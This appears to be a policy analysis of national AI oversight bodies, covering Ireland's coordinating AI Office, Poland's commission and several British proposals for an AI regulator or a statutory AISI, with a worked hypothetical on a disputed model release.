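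The government's February 2026 plan would have made the Office a market surveillance authority too, but the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, published on 17 June, removed that role. Mondaq's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) points out that this created a legal problem, because Article 70 requires a country's contact point to be a market surveillance authority. The removal also left the Office with only "coordinative, advisory, and reputational" influence. Under the bill, if two regulators each think the other is responsible for a harmful system, the Office can bring them together but cannot take the case itself.

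In June 2026 the committee on AI of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, asked for an office independent of government. The bill formally met this request by making the Office an independent legal body with a board of seven, but the enterprise minister appoints the board on the recommendation of the state's recruitment service. According to Mondaq's account of the lost surveillance role, the board then appoints the chief executive; according to Mondaq's *A Deep Dive Into The Regulation Of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the minister does. The Office must also promote AI innovation and advise the minister. These ties matter less for a coordinator than for an enforcer, because a coordinator does not decide cases against companies.

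Parliament passed the bill without amendment, and the president signed it on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026). The Act came into force on 31 July, and the Office began work under its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council. When the Office launched, the government intended to restore the missing surveillance role through secondary legislation, and the minister expected to introduce a second AI bill in the autumn.

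| | Poland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the AI Act | one new commission | existing regulators, each in its own field |
| Who appoints the leadership | the Sejm, with the Senate's consent, appoints the chair | the enterprise minister appoints the Office's board |
| Main tie to a ministry | organisational support from the digital ministry | appointment of the board |
| Duty to promote AI | yes | yes, for the coordinating Office |
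| Likely failure | the ministry weakens all enforcement at once | a harmful system falls between regulators |

Ireland spreads enforcement across many regulators, which may protect it from government better than its coordinator's weak position suggests. A minister who wanted gentler enforcement everywhere would have to influence the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and many others, several of which have legal protections of their own. In Poland, cutting one commission's staff would be enough. But Poland's commission can build a single team of specialists and cannot claim that a case belongs to another regulator. Overseeing frontier developers takes rare skills and involves the same few companies every time, so the Polish structure would be the better starting point if the commission employed its own staff.

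## British proposals for an AI regulator compared

Poland and Ireland now have AI authorities, while Britain has only proposals for one. Two parliamentary committees, a few backbench legislators and a campaign group want Parliament to create an overseer or strengthen AISI. None of their plans was government policy in December 2026. Both committees want legal powers to replace voluntary access, but they disagree about who should decide which risks are too great. Hardly any of the proposals explain how the law would protect that decision-maker from dismissal.

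### One body for every use of AI

In a September 2026 press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a "single, independent AI oversight body" on a statutory basis. According to Mondaq, the proposed body could test AI systems, forbid a launch, order a product off the market, and write binding codes of practice and punish companies that ignored them. High-risk uses would need its prior approval, and it could order remedies for individuals who cannot afford a lawsuit.

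Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* sets out the committee's reasons for wanting one body. Existing laws mostly apply to companies that use AI, rather than those that build it. The Equality Act, for example, covers services to the public but not dealings between businesses, so it may never apply to a developer. People who suffer harm often do not know which regulator to approach. Because no regulator monitors AI across the economy, a fault that appears in both a bank and a hospital may look like two unrelated accidents. The new body would keep a public record of incidents, which would make such patterns easier to spot.

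The regulator's broad remit could also weaken its oversight of frontier AI. The same body would handle complaints from job applicants whom a computer had rejected and decide whether OpenAI's next model was safe to release. Because complainants press for answers and nobody complains when a model test is skipped, the regulator could easily move staff from frontier work to complaints. A separate budget for model testing would reduce this risk.

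The committee also wants to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it. Both AISI and the new body would therefore test AI systems. If they disagreed about a model, the new body would presumably prevail, since only it could forbid the release.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, went further in his own statement, saying he wants the regulator to "set policy" as well as enforce it. That would let unelected officials decide how much risk the public should accept. Under the committee's report, Parliament would keep part of that decision, because the law would prohibit some practices after a public consultation. One proposed prohibition covers developing very powerful AI that may be able to evade human control. Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model fell into that category, and the developer would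 have a strong incentive to deny that it did.

In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposes a much weaker body, an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. Its role would resemble that of Ireland's coordinating office. Under his bill, ministers would create the Authority through regulations. A power to make regulations normally includes a power to revoke them, so ministers could later change the Authority without a new Act.

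In support of the Authority, Holmes cites a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's social effects, that 89 per cent of the public favour an independent regulator. Another peer, Lord Clement-Jones, described the same finding as support for a regulator with enforcement powers, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of parliamentary debates. The finding is therefore better evidence for the human rights committee's body than for an Authority whose main job is coordination.

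Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital privacy, wants an adequately funded authority that is independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. The authority would be able to block deployments, require audits, and oversee the public sector's purchases of AI, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Overseeing public purchases would make it more like the Comptroller and Auditor General than the regulators in the other proposals. It would need protection from ministers even if it never examined a frontier model, because it might tell the health department to abandon an expensive contract.

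### Ministers, testers and an enforcer

*Guardrails for growth*, by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposes that ministers set the limits, AISI supply the evidence and a new regulator enforce the limits. According to SCL, the regulator could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service with uncontrollable risks.

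These powers apply earlier than a power to recall a product. The committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied and distributed them. An order to withdraw a model that anyone can download may achieve very little, so the regulator has to act before release. The committee also wants the safeguards to apply during development, when a model may already be causing problems inside the company.

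Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. SCL's summary does not specify who would designate the systems. If ministers did, they could spare a favoured developer these duties by leaving its model off the list, and the regulator would be unable to enforce them for that model.

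The case for the split is that people whom voters can remove decide how much risk is acceptable, but don't decide individual cases. The European Court of Justice accepted a similar division for data protection authorities. The committee adds that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. If this were not published, a minister could quietly adjust a limit whenever an awkward case came up.

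### A statutory AISI

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the House of Lords without a party, wants to make AISI independent by law. He told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that a future British government sharing the American president's view of AI could decide overnight to repurpose AISI "or even shut it down altogether". Within seven weeks Burnham had moved AISI to another department without a vote, though it has not been repurposed or shut down.

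Tarassenko had drafted a private member's bill, one from a legislator outside the government, to make AISI an independent statutory body. It would test advanced models before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. The duty to advise Parliament would do the most for AISI's independence, because AISI could send MPs a bleak assessment without waiting for the prime minister to ask for it. As he described it to the Lords, the bill gave AISI the job of testing models but no right to demand them, so a developer could still have left AISI out, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. He has also proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI.

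AISI would advise whether a model was safe to use in Britain or whether the government should ban it. Tarassenko suggested that ministers could act on this advice with "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act of Parliament by regulations. This would be fast, but it would give ministers a very broad power based on an adviser's opinion, which they would be free to ignore.

Other proposals would make AISI the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that AISI's expertise makes it well placed to enforce a ban on superintelligence (AI smarter than humans). Concentrating scarce specialists in one institution has advantages, and Poland's government made the same argument for a single commission.

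The business committee wants a separate regulator partly because AISI has expertise but no legal power to act on it. A separate regulator may also protect AISI's working relationships with AI companies. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in Keir Starmer's government, told the Lords that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. Engineers may discuss a weakness more openly with a tester who cannot fine them. That advantage will shrink if AISI has to pass every finding to the regulator, because a company's lawyers will then treat anything said to AISI as said to the regulator. One compromise would give the company a short, fixed period to repair a fault before AISI reports it to the regulator, except in an emergency.

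### Emergency powers for ministers

Sobel wants an independent regulator, but he has also proposed a bill on superintelligence and an amendment on emergency shutdowns, both of which would give powers to ministers. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill was before Parliament by September, the latest in a series of private members' bills on controlling AI. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a prohibition and for powers to monitor and control AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

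Giving these powers to ministers is compatible with having an independent regulator. Shutting down a model that many British companies rely on could interrupt hospitals and payment systems, and ministers can organise help that a regulator cannot. However, a minister may decline to use the powers. If AISI or the regulator could publicly recommend shutting a system down, the minister would at least have to explain a refusal.

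### What the proposals leave out

In the table below, "not stated" means that neither the sponsors' announcements nor the published summaries of their plans mention the point.

| Proposal | Who holds the duty | Appointment | Removal | Budget | Power to compel access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | one independent body, number of heads not stated; AISI alongside it | not stated | not stated | not stated | developers must submit powerful models to AISI | yes, the new body |
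| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | ministers, AISI and a new regulator, number of heads not stated | not stated for the regulator | not stated for the regulator | not stated | developers must give independent evaluators access | yes, the new regulator |
| Lord Holmes's bill | an AI Authority alongside existing regulators, number of heads not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | stronger auditing duties for companies | not among the Authority's stated tasks |
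| Open Rights Group | one independent authority, number of heads not stated | not stated | not stated | "adequately funded", source not stated | the authority can require audits | yes, the authority |
| Lord Tarassenko's bill | AISI as an independent body, number of heads not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | no, AISI advises |
| Alex Sobel's bill and amendment | ministers | by the prime minister | by the prime minister, at will | government departments | monitoring powers, extent not stated | yes, ministers |

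The sponsors have thought much harder about an overseer's powers over developers than about how to protect the overseer from the government. Only the proposals that rely on ministers are clear about appointment and removal, because they use the existing constitutional rules, which give the overseer no such protection.

The human rights committee wants a single body in place of many regulators. Either one person or a board could lead such a body. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, was a single body both before and after it gained a board. The committee's proposal therefore does not imply support for a single protected officer, though its supporters may prefer one.

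If a proposal doesn't say how the regulator's members would be appointed, the officials drafting the law will tend to follow recent examples. The most obvious is the Information Commission, whose first seven non-executive members the government chose at the same time. If officials copied it for AI, ministers would appoint most of the people who might have to block a release the ministers wanted. A sponsor who wanted protection like the Comptroller's, including the opposition MP's veto over the appointment, would have to ask for it explicitly.

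"Independent" and "accountable to Parliament" are also ambiguous. Open Rights Group specifies independence from the government and industry, while the human rights committee's press release leaves open whom its proposed body would be independent of. "Accountable to Parliament" could mean that the regulator's head is an officer of Parliament whom ministers cannot remove, or merely that the head sends MPs an annual report.

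### A disputed release

A hypothetical case shows how the business committee's split would work and how it compares with a single protected officer. Ministers have banned the sale of any model that succeeds in more than 5 per cent of attempts at a simulated attack on a power network. A developer tries the attack 100 times, sees two successes and declares the model safe. AISI's testers word their requests differently, get seven successes in 100 attempts and think the model is unsafe.

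With so few attempts, chance strongly affects both results. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.6 to 7 per cent from the developer's test and about 3 to 14 per cent from AISI's, calculated by a method suited to small counts. Neither test settles whether the model is over the limit, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

The committee requires the developer to substantiate its safety claim. Two successes in 100 attempts do not show that the true rate is below 5 per cent, so the regulator can delay the release and demand more attempts under an independent tester. If 400 attempts produced eight successes, the likely range for the true rate would narrow to between about 1 and 4 per cent, and the release could go ahead. If the law instead required AISI to prove the model dangerous, with the same limit and test results, its seven successes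 would not be enough, and the developer could start selling that day.

The burden of proof also gives some protection against the prime minister, who controls AISI's department. If the Cabinet Office withheld AISI's result, the regulator would see only the developer's two successes, but those would still not be sufficient proof, and it could order an independent test. A regulator that could act only on AISI's evidence would have to let the release proceed.

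Under this design, a minister who wanted the model on sale could not overrule the regulator but could raise the limit to 10 per cent, so that the developer's original result would pass. Whether this was legitimate would depend on how openly it was done. If the minister had to publish the new limit with reasons and apply it to every developer, MPs could object before the model went on sale. If the minister could exempt a named model, splitting powers between minister and regulator would not protect anyone from political pressure.

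Suppose instead that a single protected officer does the testing and can also forbid a release. The officer sees both results, concludes that the developer has not proved its case, and stops the release that afternoon. No minister can delay the evidence, because the officer's own staff produced it. But the officer has already called the model unsafe, so may be reluctant to admit a mistake when judging the company's reply. Under the committee's design, AISI runs the test, so the regulator has less reason to defend it.

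An officer who could only inspect would publish the seven successes and leave a minister to decide whether to allow the release. The public would learn of AISI's result before the minister could allow it.

More invented numbers help show where the officer's advantage lies. Suppose the model is too dangerous, and there is a 0.8 probability that ministers have set a usable limit in time, a 0.9 probability that the bad result reaches whoever has to act, and a 0.8 probability that they then act. Suppose also that these steps are independent.

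| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of stopping the model |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's split | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.58 |
| One officer who applies the ministers' limit | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.58 |
| One officer who sets the limit too | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The committee's split, with a default limit in the statute | 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |

The officer would not have to wait for ministers to set a limit. This advantage matters in practice because the first of the committee's ten gaps is that Britain has no definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds. But setting limits is also the step with the best democratic reason for staying with ministers, and Parliament could avoid the wait by writing a default limit into the statute, to apply until ministers replaced it. Protected tenure might also make an officer more willing to act or better placed to get the evidence, but Parliament could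 give the same tenure to the head of the committee's regulator and the head of AISI.

### Objections to a single regulator

Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, told the Lords he did not support a single AI regulator. He favoured a short law requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles, which they would balance against their duties on growth and innovation. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, thought one regulator could not possibly cover health, defence, education and the media, and that it would be more manageable for each regulator to deal with AI in its own field.

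Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government in the same debate, defended regulation at the point of use, arguing that regulators already understand the risks, consumers and competition in their sectors. She also warned, speaking only of legal services, that a single AI regulator would risk duplicating existing functions. The same concern applies wherever a capable regulator already exists. In January 2026 the government had written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI.

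These are good objections to the body the human rights committee proposed. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, also doubt that a central body would know enough about fields as different as medicine and law, and conclude that it would have to work closely with existing regulators. The objections are much weaker against a regulator that covers only frontier developers. A body that examines how a few companies train and test their models would not need to understand conveyancing or radiology, and it would not duplicate the work of any existing regulator.

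Holmes asked Lloyd what happens in a field that has no competent regulator, and how anyone could get consistent treatment without some guiding direction. She answered that regulation has to balance consistency against suitability for each sector, and that consistency is not always the first priority. This is a fair answer to his second question but doesn't address the first, which is the one that matters for frontier models. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, had argued earlier in the debate that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos show that serious risks can originate during development.

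Lord Young, another Conservative, objected to regulation more generally. He argued that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to AISI for testing showed that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Companies may gain from a reputation for safety, but Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 three months later undercut his example.

Young also argued that red tape favours rich companies that can afford compliance departments. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules, which TechRadar suggests could strengthen the companies best able to pay for independent testing. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small firms. They would be hardest on a new competitor that had just crossed the threshold without OpenAI's income or staff. A regulator could help by basing its fees on revenue, or by doing the first assessment for free.

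Young preferred international rules, developed with the United States and built into trade agreements. Lord Thomas, a former lord chief justice, saw merit in international regulation but thought Britain should start with its own principles. Waiting for agreement with Washington looks riskier since the White House reportedly intervened against British testing in September.

Harper also warned that legislation could take so long that the technology would have moved on, as he thought had happened with the Online Safety Act after seven years of discussion. But TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports Sobel's argument that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means recognising growing risks too late. Harper's concern is a reason to legislate in stages. A short Act could within months establish AISI in law and give it a right to demand models,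 while Parliament debated the regulator.

### The government's response and the state of the bills

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November 2026. On 17 November, Ludlam and colleagues were still advising businesses to look out for it. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth*, published in November, would be due in January 2027.

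Burnham's evidence to senior MPs on 30 November came closest to a response. He proposed four international safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Humans should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. The proposal for independent experts overlaps with the committees' demand for independent verification. But Burnham also offered the expertise of AISI, which is independent of the developers but not of him, for the independent evaluation of models.

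He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree these safeguards as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. *Guardrails for growth* had asked ministers to publish their objectives for Britain's year leading the G20, so on this point the government is moving towards what the committee asked for. The committee also said that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. WSOC-TV reported that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so the compact may be slow to agree.

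Burnham's new AI Cabinet Committee strengthens coordination among ministers but gives no one protected tenure. According to LBC, he said he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister in the cabinet but is now glad he did. With different advice, he might not have included the post, and a successor can still abolish it.

None of the bills was close to becoming law. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* lists Holmes's bill under a parliamentary session that ended before the King's Speech of May 2026. Private members' bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a session, and in June Holmes was still pressing the government to legislate. Tarassenko's bill was unsuccessful in the ballot that gives some peers' bills priority. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is a private member's bill, and these rarely pass unless the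 government gives them time. Amendments such as Sobel's do not have to compete for time in this way because they attach to a bill already before Parliament, but a government with a Commons majority can defeat them.

The government has not introduced an AI safety bill of its own. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI regulation bill. It announced a regulating for growth bill, which would let companies test new products, including AI, under relaxed rules. The business committee wants its AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, which will probably begin in 2027. Even if ministers accept the recommendation, AISI is likely to spend most of that year testing models with developers' permission.
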